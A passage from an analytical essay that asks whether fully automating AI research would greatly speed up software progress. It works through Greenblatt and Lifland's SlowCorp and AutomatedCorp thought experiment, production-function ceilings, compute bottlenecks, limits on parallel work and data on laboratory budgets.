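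| Range above today's labour | Researchers per chip at the top of the range | Chance that saturation begins within the jump | Chance of a speed-up below 2 | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 orders of magnitude | 4 | 85% | 26% | 3.9 |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 400 | 57% | 17% | 7.6 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 400 million | 28% | 9% | 10 |

The second column converts all labour into people working at normal speed at a company with NormalCorp's 10 million chips. This helps readers judge whether a range is believable. Six orders of magnitude above NormalCorp's 4,000 staff is four billion people, or about half of humanity. Twelve orders would require extra researchers to remain useful until there were 400 million of them for every chip. That seems very generous, even though some of the labour could be better thinking instead of more people. A narrower range makes saturation within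 the jump more likely, but at six orders a speed-up below 2 is still improbable.

The chance of reaching saturation also depends on how we measure labour. The figure of 2,500 ignores coordination losses. With Greenblatt's allowance for them, AutomatedCorp's labour is about 160 times NormalCorp's, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. The chance then falls from 28% to 18% if the range is twelve orders, and from 57% to 37% if it is six. A forecaster could choose either measure without knowing anything more about AI research.

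The 28% does not show that the jump has a 72% chance of avoiding saturation. *Cosmic Confusions* (Norton, 2010) explains why with an example about the value of Planck's constant, a basic quantity in physics, in other universes. If we knew that a random process scattered the values widely, we would have good evidence that the value in any one universe lay outside a given small interval. If we know nothing about the values, we have no evidence either way. An evenly spread probability describes the first situation, but people often use it for the second.

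Norton calls one result of this confusion the *inductive disjunctive fallacy*. The fallacy is to add up the probabilities of many possibilities that the evidence neither favours nor disfavours, and treat the total as strong support. The 72% is a sum of this kind, since nobody knows of a process that scatters saturation points over twelve orders of magnitude. Norton proposes giving up probabilities in cases of complete ignorance and assigning every undecided possibility the same neutral status.

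His approach gives forecasters no number to plan with, and people who have to prepare for automated research may reasonably want one. They can still calculate what various ranges imply if they treat each range as an assumption. Used this way, the aliens argument counts against being confident that saturation begins exactly at today's level, but it doesn't show that AutomatedCorp would stay below the saturation point.

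### Evidence that the aliens would lack

A sceptic can reply that we do know something about our position. Suppose a company has just enough compute each year to train one frontier model, and a near-frontier experiment takes 1% of that compute. The company could then run a hundred of these experiments a year, and NormalCorp would have forty people for each. The aliens, like SlowCorp, would have only 16 researcher-years, or about eight weeks of one person's time per experiment. They would barely have time to write the code for their experiments, let alone think about the results, so they would have little reason to ask for more chips. Our researchers do ask for more chips, and our companies also pay very high salaries for the best people.

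If this is right, we can tell that we are not the aliens. Greenblatt and Lifland say that anyone who believes today's labour is near saturation must expect people at SlowCorp to observe something different, and the sceptic can now say what. The difference may be less clear than it sounds, because the aliens could use spare chips to search automatically through millions of model designs, much as evolution produced brains by trying out variations, without researchers. But it seems hard to deny that a company with eight weeks of thinking per experiment would look very different from one with forty full-time staff.

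The requests for more chips don't show where returns to extra labour fall off. AutomatedCorp would have the equivalent of 100,000 people for each of the hundred experiments. Researchers at NormalCorp would want more chips whether extra people stopped being useful at fifty per experiment or at fifty thousand. Their requests are good evidence that labour isn't the only thing holding research back, but very weak evidence that more labour wouldn't help.

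The sceptic needs a natural scale for labour. Caves shows how much difference a scale makes with the example of a woman turning fifty. Gott's rule gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150, which nobody believes, because we know roughly how long people live. If we knew how many researchers a single experiment can usefully occupy, we could similarly set the aliens aside and do the calculation, but nobody has a reliable figure for that.

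The sceptic might also say that companies choose their position. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) defends his rule for predicting how long things will last with a long list of successful predictions, but says he wouldn't use it on a marriage while at the wedding. Guests are there because the marriage is beginning, so the timing of their visit isn't random. A laboratory's mix of staff and chips isn't random either. Managers hire more people when they have idle chips and buy more chips when they have idle staff, so how companies divide their spending is evidence about their position.

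Greenblatt and Lifland have a partial answer. Companies can choose how many people to employ, but at any salary they cannot hire someone who thinks fifty times faster, or many people who are much better than the best now available. Those limits come from human biology and are unrelated to how many chips AI companies own. Managers may therefore have hired researchers until adding more brought only modest gains, while greater speed or quality would still help a great deal. About half of AutomatedCorp's 3.4 orders of magnitude come from speed.

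### What a large slowdown would show

The other reply supports Greenblatt. If SlowCorp would be ten times slower, labour can't have been saturated at a level far below ours. The slowdown therefore seems to be evidence that more labour helps.

Learning that SlowCorp is much slower lets us rule out a sharp saturation point well below us, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the points above us. Caves works through the same problem for the Berlin Wall. A visitor who learns that the Wall is eight years old can rule out every total lifetime shorter than eight years. The relative odds of all longer lifetimes stay the same, so 20 years is as likely compared with 40 as it was before.

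The example with invented ranges already includes this evidence, because it puts saturation somewhere above today's labour. A forecaster who starts from the 28% or the 57% and then lowers it because SlowCorp would be so slow is counting that evidence twice.

The slowdown also breaks the symmetry between the two jumps. Before we form any view about SlowCorp, saturation could lie on either side of us, so we have no reason to expect more from either jump. Once we accept that the lower jump brings the full factor of ten, only the upper one can still run into saturation. In the simple picture behind the table, AutomatedCorp could then gain at most a factor of ten, and the average gain is lower. Greenblatt could avoid this conclusion if returns increased at higher levels, for instance because much better researchers would discover methods that nobody can see today. That would need a separate argument,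 because uncertainty about our position doesn't imply increasing returns.

Returns may also diminish gradually, and SlowCorp is a poor test of whether they do. It has 1/250 of NormalCorp's labour, and nearly all of the slowdown could come from the lowest part of that range. A company with half of NormalCorp's labour is a better test. If a tenfold slowdown were spread evenly over the 250-fold difference, each halving of labour would make research about a quarter slower. Someone who thinks that halving NormalCorp's labour would slow research by only 2% believes that returns have already flattened, however slow SlowCorp would be.

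People also have a better basis for that guess, because laboratories sometimes gain or lose a sizeable share of their staff, but none has ever had to work at a fiftieth of its normal speed. A loss of a quarter would be evidence against a gradual levelling-off near today's position. It wouldn't rule out an abrupt limit just above that position, like the one the restaurant reaches when its oven is full.

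## How labour and compute combine in a formula

People who disagree about whether returns to labour level off can each write their view as a production function. The function specifies the gain from doubling labour at every starting level, including levels no laboratory has reached, so we can check what a guess about SlowCorp implies for AutomatedCorp.

### A formula in which no level is special

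Economists often start with the *Cobb-Douglas* function, which Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas used in the 1920s to describe American manufacturing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates AI progress after AI systems take over the research, includes this version:

pace of software progress = L^α × C^(1 − α) × S^(−β)

L is research labour, C is experiment compute and S is how good the software already is. The last factor shrinks as S grows, because the easy discoveries run out. If two companies have the same compute and start from the same software, only the factor L^α differs between them.

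The exponent α determines how much extra labour helps. Forethought's median assumption is 0.5, so four times the labour doubles the pace. To allow for duplicated work, the model counts labour as thinking speed times staff^0.6, so extra staff help less than extra speed. If a company replaced each employee with 30 copies who think 30 times faster, the extra staff would multiply the pace by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2.8, and the extra speed would multiply it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together they would make research about 15 times faster.

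We can put Greenblatt and Lifland's three companies through the same steps, leaving out differences in talent.

| Compared with NormalCorp | SlowCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 5 times fewer | 50 times more |
| Effect of staff on the pace | 1.6 times slower | 3.2 times faster |
| Thinking speed | 50 times slower | 50 times faster |
| Effect of speed on the pace | 7.1 times slower | 7.1 times faster |
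| Total effect | about 11 times slower | about 23 times faster |

No level of labour is special in this formula. Doubling everyone's speed multiplies the pace by 1.41, and doubling the staff multiplies it by 1.23, whether the company starts from SlowCorp's position or AutomatedCorp's. AutomatedCorp gains more than SlowCorp loses only because its change in staff is larger. AutomatedCorp also has to use a fifth of its chips to run its AI researchers, which lowers its gain in pace from 23 times to about 20 times.

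These results are close to Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20, but the agreement is weak support for them. The results depend heavily on Forethought's assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. With α at 0.3, SlowCorp is about 4 times slower and AutomatedCorp 7 times faster. With α at 0.7, the figures are 30 and 80. Extra labour also never stops helping in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so a high speed-up calculated with it can't be evidence that labour is far from saturation.

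### A formula with a ceiling

The *constant-elasticity* formula allows for saturation:

pace = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Labour and compute are easiest to measure in multiples of what NormalCorp has, so that C, L and the pace all start at 1. The substitution parameter ρ determines how well labour can replace compute. The weight a shows how much each input matters at the starting point, where 1% more compute raises the pace by about a% and 1% more labour raises it by about (1 − a)%. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, which is why *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats the two formulas as cases of a single function.

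The ceiling is the value that the pace approaches as L grows without limit while C stays at 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, so the labour term does too, and the pace approaches a^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, for example, a thousand times the labour gives an L^ρ of 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.06. With equal weights and the same ρ, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6.

| ρ | Ceiling if compute's weight is 1/3 | Ceiling if it is 1/2 | Ceiling if it is 2/3 |
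|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 59,000 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 243 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 16 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

In its note on compute bottlenecks, Forethought sets both weights to a half and calls the weight less important than ρ. But the weight strongly affects the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, raising compute's weight from a half to two thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to 7.6, about as much as lowering ρ to −0.34 with equal weights would.

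The ceiling also depends on what the penalty for duplicated work applies to. Forethought's simple calculation applies it only to the number of staff. Whitfill and Wu instead raise the whole formula to a power of at most 1, which makes sense if simultaneous experiments also duplicate each other. If that power were 0.6, the ceiling of 32 would fall to 8, and the ceiling of 5.7 to 2.8.

Values of ρ come mostly from studies of other industries, and Forethought finds their implications hard to believe. It considers a ceiling below 10 implausible, because unlimited labour could find better ideas, design better experiments and optimise every part of the software. For the ceiling to be at least 10, ρ must be at least −0.3 if labour and compute have equal weights, or at least −0.18 if compute's weight is two thirds. These limits on ρ follow from an opinion about what unlimited researchers could achieve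 with today's chips, so they give a sceptic who finds a ceiling of 5 believable no reason to change their mind.

### A thousandfold more labour and a thousandfold less

Suppose one company has a thousand times NormalCorp's labour and another has a thousandth of it, both with the same compute as NormalCorp. The table shows the results for both companies, and for SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp, using equal weights. As before, the calculation leaves out talent and counts staff with an exponent of 0.6. All the numbers are calculated from the formula, not observed.

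| ρ | Speed-up with 1,000 times the labour | Slowdown with 1/1,000 of the labour | SlowCorp's slowdown | AutomatedCorp's speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 11 | 23 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 96 | 20 | 9 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 206 | 32 | 4.6 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 500 | 66 | 2.0 |

Apart from rounding, the speed-up from having a thousand times as much labour, multiplied by the slowdown from having a thousandth as much, always gives 1,000. With equal weights, swapping the amounts of labour and compute doesn't change the speed of research, so a company with 1,000 units of labour and 1 of compute is as fast as one with 1 unit of labour and 1,000 of compute. The formula also has constant returns to scale, meaning that a thousand times as much of both inputs makes research a thousand times as fast. The second company has a thousand times as much of both inputs as a company with 1/1,000 of a unit of labour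 and 1 of compute, so the first two companies are both a thousand times as fast as the third.

In symbols, with x for the change in labour:

speed-up = [(1 + x^ρ)/2]^(1/ρ) = x × [(1 + x^(−ρ))/2]^(1/ρ) = x / slowdown

NormalCorp lies somewhere between the two companies, and ρ determines where. The further NormalCorp is ahead of the slow company, the less far the fast company can be ahead of NormalCorp. So in this family of formulas, someone who thinks the slowdown would be larger should expect a smaller speed-up.

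### What this does to the SlowCorp inference

Greenblatt and Lifland infer a large speed-up from a large slowdown. This inference works in the Cobb-Douglas formula, where a higher labour exponent increases both the slowdown and the speed-up. It fails if the slowdown is large because ρ is well below zero.

A forecaster's guess that SlowCorp would be 30 times slower fits two very different predictions for AutomatedCorp equally well. If labour is very productive at every level, with ρ at 0 and a labour exponent of 0.7, AutomatedCorp would be about 79 times faster than NormalCorp. If the weights are equal and ρ is about −0.36, it would be only about 5 times faster.

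Greenblatt's premise is that SlowCorp would be at least ten times slower. Slowdowns of 11, 20 and 32 all satisfy it, but in the table they go with speed-ups of 23, 9 and 4.6 respectively. The conclusion therefore depends on his other premise, that today's level of labour isn't special. The arithmetic shows that arguing for an even slower SlowCorp doesn't support that other premise, though it doesn't refute it either.

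The forecaster can learn more by also guessing how fast NormalCorp would progress with twice the labour. Doubling labour raises the pace by 62% on the view that leads to 79, and by 38% on the view that leads to 5. People may find the effect of a doubling easier to judge, because it is much closer to what laboratories have experienced. Together, the two guesses determine the weight and ρ, if the formula holds all the way from SlowCorp to AutomatedCorp.

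The effect of a small change in labour barely depends on ρ, so a laboratory would need an extremely precise measurement to estimate ρ from that effect alone. With equal weights, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% at ρ = 0, 40% at −0.2 and 38% at −0.4. The differences are much larger for a thousandfold increase, which would multiply the pace by 32, 10 and 4.9 respectively. Forethought calls extrapolation this far "truly heroic", since studies of ρ often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, and nobody has tested the formula over several orders of magnitude.

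Forethought considers ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely and says that predictions within that range differ little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This seems to understate the difference, because predictions at the two ends of the range already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown a thousandfold. AutomatedCorp's speed-up is 23 at one end and 9 at the other. Only the first is above 20, beyond which Greenblatt finds it somewhat hard to avoid three years' worth of AI progress within one year.

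### Where equal weights put today's laboratories

Using equal weights assumes that today's laboratories are exactly halfway through the decline in labour's effect on the pace. At ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour raises the pace by 0.94% at a company with a thousandth of NormalCorp's labour, by 0.5% at NormalCorp, and by 0.06% at a company with a thousand times as much. This treats today's level of labour as special, though less sharply than an abrupt limit would, and nothing in the formula justifies that assumption.

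The slow aliens would underestimate their ceiling if they copied the assumption. Suppose they have a thousandth of our labour and the same compute, and the true formula has equal weights at our level and ρ = −0.4. If they set the weights equal at their own level, they would calculate a ceiling of about 6 times their present pace, when the true ceiling is more than 1,100 times that pace. The true ceiling is so high because they have so little labour that compute barely limits their pace.

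The aliens could measure this weight in their own research, though, instead of borrowing it from other fields as they would a base rate. If they added 1% to their labour and saw progress rise by 0.94%, they would know that compute wasn't their main constraint. A laboratory's budget split may also reveal the weight, since a company that gets the same gain from its last dollar on labour as on compute should spend more on the input that matters more. Greenblatt grants that such a balance could make the loss from cutting an input larger than the gain from adding to it. He compares it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times as much would barely improve it. He doubts that the effect is large in AI research, because the field's compute has varied by more than seven orders of magnitude without an obvious break in progress.

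### Compute or the number of experiments

That reply depends on raw computing power being the right thing to count. A commenter under Greenblatt and Lifland's post objects that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number hasn't risen with compute because the largest training runs have grown too. The commenter asks readers to imagine that chips had multiplied since 2012 but nobody could run an experiment larger than those of that year. The extra chips would probably have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments.

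Whitfill and Wu write this view as a formula by replacing compute with

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

where x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a laboratory has as much compute for research as for its largest training run, and experiments a thousandth of that size are informative enough, it can run a thousand of them. Better algorithms don't raise the number, because they make research and training more efficient in the same proportion. The choice between the two counts matters a great deal. In Whitfill and Wu's data from four AI companies, labour looks like a good substitute for raw compute but almost no substitute for near-frontier experiments.

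Forethought argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments limited software progress, it should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is a reasonable objection to a strict limit but a weaker one to a partial limit, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and could have made up for the drop in experiments.

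Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could also aim for a training run of about 10²⁵ operations, giving up roughly three orders of magnitude in size, and run many experiments near that scale. He estimates that this would set the company back by a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. At twenty times the normal pace, it would make up four years in about ten weeks. The plan works only if research at the smaller scale goes that fast. The commenter finds the plan plausible but points out that some methods can't be discovered on models too weak to benefit from them.

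### Steps that must happen in sequence

In both formulas, a company with enough labour and chips could progress at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that no real company could do this. He imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times.

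AI research is hard to speed up by doing more work in parallel, for two reasons. First, some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell proposes that useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the supply of researchers or the technology for dividing and recombining their work.

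Waiting for training runs could severely limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose each round of research at NormalCorp takes six weeks, with four spent thinking and two spent on a training run that nobody can shorten. Researchers who think fifty times faster finish a round in just over two weeks, a speed-up of 2.9. Researchers who think fifty times more slowly need 202 weeks, a slowdown of 34. For fifty-times-faster thinking to give a speed-up above 20, the training run would have to take less than about two days of the six weeks. Strict alternation between thinking and waiting is equivalent to the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = −1 and compute's weight equal to the share of time spent waiting.

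Real laboratories avoid much of this waiting by working on one experiment while another runs, and they can learn a lot from short runs. But some waiting will remain, and Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison leaves it out, so a forecaster must reduce AutomatedCorp's speed-up before applying it to a real company.

The coordination limit would mainly reduce the gain from extra staff. If nobody could use more than 4,000 researchers at once, AutomatedCorp's figure of 23 in the Cobb-Douglas calculation would fall to the 7.1 that comes from speed. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. He therefore thinks switching from human to AI staff could raise the limit a great deal in one step, without removing it.

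Later growth depends on how fast the limit keeps rising. If the technology for dividing work improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual forecasts of a feedback loop still apply. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, an explosion still comes but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell has no estimate of which case applies to AI.

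Trammell's argument shows that there is some limit to the number of researchers a laboratory can use today, but not that the limit is near the present number. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing their work, which suggests that most fields have been working below the limit. A large slowdown at SlowCorp wouldn't be evidence about the limit either, because a limit on large teams wouldn't affect a company with 800 people.

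### Better researchers and tasks that only humans can do

The calculations for the three companies leave out talent, which could enter the formulas in two ways. If a brilliant researcher is worth several ordinary ones, talent multiplies labour and the ceiling stays the same. But talent multiplies compute if brilliant researchers choose experiments from which they learn twice as much, and the ceiling then doubles. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, it would rise from 5.7 to 11.3 with no additional chips.

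*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, supports the second possibility. It estimates that the gain from this judgement, expressed as a multiple of compute, doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of AI ability. When this rate is used in a published forecasting model, better judgement alone produces accelerating progress in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. Both figures assume that the rate continues throughout the forecast, and the benchmark doesn't measure every part of research judgement.

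Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring labour with a single number. If quantity can always replace quality, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* uses a similar division and adds that the gain from AI also depends on how much the remaining tasks slow down the others.

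In Tadepalli's model, tasks that only humans can do create a ceiling. Let h be their share of all tasks and σ a measure of how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, total research effort can't exceed

human effort × (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

With his baseline σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times human effort when people are needed for half the tasks, and about 370 times when they are needed for a tenth. If tasks couldn't compensate for each other at all, σ would be 0 and the ceilings would be 2 times and 10 times.

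A forecaster could easily mistake this ceiling for a limit set by compute. If AI systems did half of a laboratory's research, running ten times as many of them might hardly help, even if the laboratory had plenty of chips for experiments. The ceiling wouldn't apply to AutomatedCorp, because it has no tasks that only humans can do. Small gains during partial automation are therefore poor evidence about the gains from full automation.

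Tadepalli finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Improving efficiency alone leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. He estimates r, the returns to research, separately for each. The work AI systems do per unit of compute has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and laboratories' research staff about 2.4-fold, so r for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the work still left to humans, which gives an r of 3.45.

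Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from the published ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The 49% figure depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. The four estimates of that rate he combines range from 0.09 to 1.17 on a logarithmic scale, or from about 9% to 220% a year. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a related simulation that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

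In Tadepalli's model, compute only runs the AI researchers. The model includes no compute for experiments, as he notes, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop AutomatedCorp.

### How far software can still improve

There is some limit to how good software can get on given chips, however many researchers a company has. The distance to that limit is separate from saturation. A laboratory could have enormous improvements left to discover and still gain nothing from extra researchers if it had no chips to test their ideas. The distance to the limit mainly affects how long a speed-up could last.

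Forethought puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the software that first automates AI research. A person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning, while the first AI system able to do all AI research might take 10²⁸ to train. That suggests a gap of four orders of magnitude, which Forethought widens to a range of two to six. It then guesses how much more efficient the best possible training could be than human learning.

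| Source of improvement over human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of that size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
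| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives fourteen. Forethought considers fourteen extremely high and suspects that the figure includes some gains twice, so it lowers the upper estimate to ten. Adding the gap of two to six orders of magnitude gives the final range.

The largest item comes from applying a rule for language models to the brain. Such models learn most efficiently from about twenty pieces of text per adjustable connection. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, if it takes in one a second. The rule suggests that training could reach the brain's level with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows whether the rule holds for brains.

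Six months earlier, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated the distance at 9 to 17 orders of magnitude. They assumed a fixed gap of five orders of magnitude between AI and human learning and guessed 4 to 12 for the rest. The low end of the later estimate is three orders of magnitude smaller only because it allows for a smaller gap. For comparison, the largest measured gain in training efficiency that Forethought cites is two orders of magnitude over three years.

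If software normally improves tenfold a year and AutomatedCorp's research suddenly goes twenty times faster, the company would cover six orders of magnitude in under four months and even a generous sixteen in under ten. In practice, progress would slow down before that. Forethought's model starts r at a median of 1.2 and lowers it steadily as software approaches its limit. The value falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance, or a little under two orders of magnitude out of eleven, and from then on each doubling takes longer than the last.

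Some of the gain in research speed will also come before full automation. Forethought points out that if AI systems can eventually speed up research thirtyfold, weaker ones may already have sped it up tenfold and made many of the easier discoveries. People at the laboratory would then experience the final step as a threefold speed-up, even though research would be thirty times as fast as with human researchers alone.

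## What AI companies' staff and computing data show

AI companies decide how many researchers to employ and how many chips to buy. If they choose well, they should end up with a mix in which both matter. This is the best reason to expect that today's research labour is at a special level for some reason other than coincidence. Greenblatt's comparison with growing wheat shows how this could work.

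### How a budget could create a privileged point

Suppose a hectare of wheat can use 5,000 cubic metres of water in a season. If a farmer has more water than her fields can use, she gets more wheat by buying land, and if her fields are dry, she gets more by buying water. She stops adjusting when another dollar would add the same amount of wheat whether she spent it on land or water. With 100 hectares, she will have about 500,000 cubic metres of water. A hundredth of that would leave 99 hectares dry, and a hundred times as much would add almost no wheat.

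NormalCorp may have matched its staff to its chips in the same way. If so, SlowCorp has far too little labour for its chips and AutomatedCorp has far too much, so SlowCorp could lose a lot while AutomatedCorp gains little.

This is also a reply to the argument about slow aliens. The aliens have as much computing power as we do, but an alien company that balanced its spending between chips and researchers would buy fewer chips, to match its slower researchers. If it then got researchers as fast as ours but no more chips, it might gain little. Every species could be at a privileged point, because each would have bought chips to match its own researchers.

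But a balanced budget isn't evidence that the returns to research labour change sharply at some point. A company can balance its budget under any of the formulas, including Cobb-Douglas, where doubling labour helps equally at every level. Wheat has such a point because a field can use only so much water. If research labour has one too, a balanced budget would explain why companies are at that point.

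### What the split of spending measures

A balanced budget does show how much each input matters at the current level. If the last dollar brings the same gain from either input, then

effect of 1% more compute / effect of 1% more labour = spending on compute / spending on labour.

Ho and Whitfill apply this to OpenAI's 2024 budget, which contained $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share is 59%. If 1% more of both inputs makes research 1% faster, then 1% more compute costs $10 million and speeds up research by 0.59%, while 1% more labour costs $7 million and speeds it up by 0.41%. A million dollars spent on either input therefore speeds up research by about 0.06%.

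When Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, add payments in shares and include a wider set of research costs, compute's share rises to about 75%. Their central estimate is 67%. Tom Davidson uses 50% in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He reasons that top researchers earn very high salaries and also want more chips, so neither input can be close to worthless. This is a good argument against extreme weights, but it gives no reason to prefer 50% to 67%.

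### Speed that money cannot buy

Greenblatt doubts that balanced budgets matter much here, partly because AI companies can't pay for much faster or much better researchers, so their budgets reflect only the value of more staff. Making researchers faster should be worth more than adding staff, because new staff partly duplicate their colleagues' work and faster thinking doesn't.

We can estimate how much more by again counting labour as thinking speed times staff^0.6, so 1% more staff adds only 0.6% to labour. Compute takes 67% of spending, so 1% more staff has half the effect of 1% more compute. A 1% increase in labour therefore has 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, times the effect of 1% more compute, which makes labour's weight in the formula 45% rather than 33%.

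The table shows what three spending splits imply for the companies in the thought experiment. It leaves out talent and sets ρ to zero, so there is no ceiling.

| Compute's share of spending | SlowCorp's slowdown, no duplication | AutomatedCorp's speed-up, no duplication | SlowCorp's slowdown, with duplication | AutomatedCorp's speed-up, with duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 10 | 25 | 14 | 29 |
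| 67% | 6 | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| 75% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |

With duplication, the middle row is close to Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20. His reply is therefore somewhat persuasive, because a company that seems to spend most of its budget on chips could still gain a lot from faster thinking.

However, faster thinking doesn't remove a ceiling, because the formula still counts it as labour, and fixed compute limits what any amount of labour can do. With the same 67% split and ρ at −0.4, AutomatedCorp would be only about 4 times faster than NormalCorp, and SlowCorp would be 27 times slower.

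### How the split should change

A single reading of the budget can't reveal ρ, but a change in the budget can. In the constant-elasticity formula, a balanced company divides its spending like this:

spending on compute / spending on labour = [a/(1 − a)] × (C/L)^ρ

The table shows labour's share of a company's spending at three levels of labour. The company has the same amount of compute at each level, and spends equally on labour and compute at the middle level.

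| ρ | A thousandth of the labour | The balanced level | A thousand times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.4 | 94% | 50% | 6% |

An observer can learn nothing about ρ from the middle column alone, but could use two columns to tell a formula with a low ceiling from one without a ceiling, if the company keeps its budget balanced.

AI research has undergone such a change. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that compute has grown by over seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom. Greenblatt estimates elsewhere that the number of people working on frontier AI grew by three or perhaps four orders of magnitude. If compute grew by seven orders of magnitude and the number of people by three, compute per person has grown 10,000-fold.

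With ρ at −0.4, spending on compute relative to labour should have fallen since 2012 by a factor of 10,000^0.4, or about 40. If compute takes 67% of spending today, its share would have been nearly 99% in 2012. But three researchers trained AlexNet on two consumer graphics cards, which cost far less than their time. Greenblatt similarly argues that if labour and compute were poor substitutes, compute's share of companies' budgets should shrink as chips get cheaper, a prediction he calls "very false".

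More recent figures are also evidence against −0.4. Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI after late 2022 imply that its compute spending grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Compute's share must have risen unless pay per employee grew by more than half each year. But the compute figure covers all of OpenAI's compute spending, so some of the rise may come from serving users.

Greenblatt also thinks more labour would obviously have helped three or four years earlier, when companies had a hundredth of the compute. If labour and compute substitute poorly for each other, the compute added since then should have made labour the scarce input, and more labour should now bring enormous gains. It would be odd for both inputs to stay so important while their ratio changed this much. Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula, and it made him more confident that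 ρ is above −0.2 if raw compute is the right input.

### Chips or near-frontier experiments

Davidson counters that the scarce input may be near-frontier experiments, and that the number a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of its total compute to the compute used in its largest training run. Both quantities have grown by many orders of magnitude, so their ratio has changed much less. Davidson guesses that the number of possible experiments has shrunk slightly over the past decade. He estimates that research labour has grown about 100-fold, or about 10-fold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits.

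With these numbers, the budget should move in the opposite direction, because labour has become ten times more plentiful relative to experiments. If ρ is −0.4 and spending was equal at the start, compute's share should have risen from 50% to about 72%, which is inside Ho and Whitfill's range. Companies would be spending more on chips because each useful experiment needs more of them. The growing importance of compute in AI budgets is therefore consistent both with chips replacing labour easily and with near-frontier experiments hardly replacing it at all.

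Labour also remains useful in the second account, though the effect of 1% more labour would have fallen from 0.5% to about 0.28%. Greenblatt's seven orders of magnitude can't rule out a gradual decline of this kind.

Data on spending suggest that laboratories can run a fair number of these experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training of released models. The other $4.5 billion would pay for 900 experiments that each cost a hundredth of that $500 million. Some of that money also went to generating training data and other work, so 900 is an upper estimate. If NormalCorp could run 900 such experiments, it would have between four and five people for each, compared with forty in the earlier example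 with a hundred experiments. With so few people per experiment, it is easier to believe that a few more researchers, or much faster ones, would still be useful.

### Whether small findings carry over

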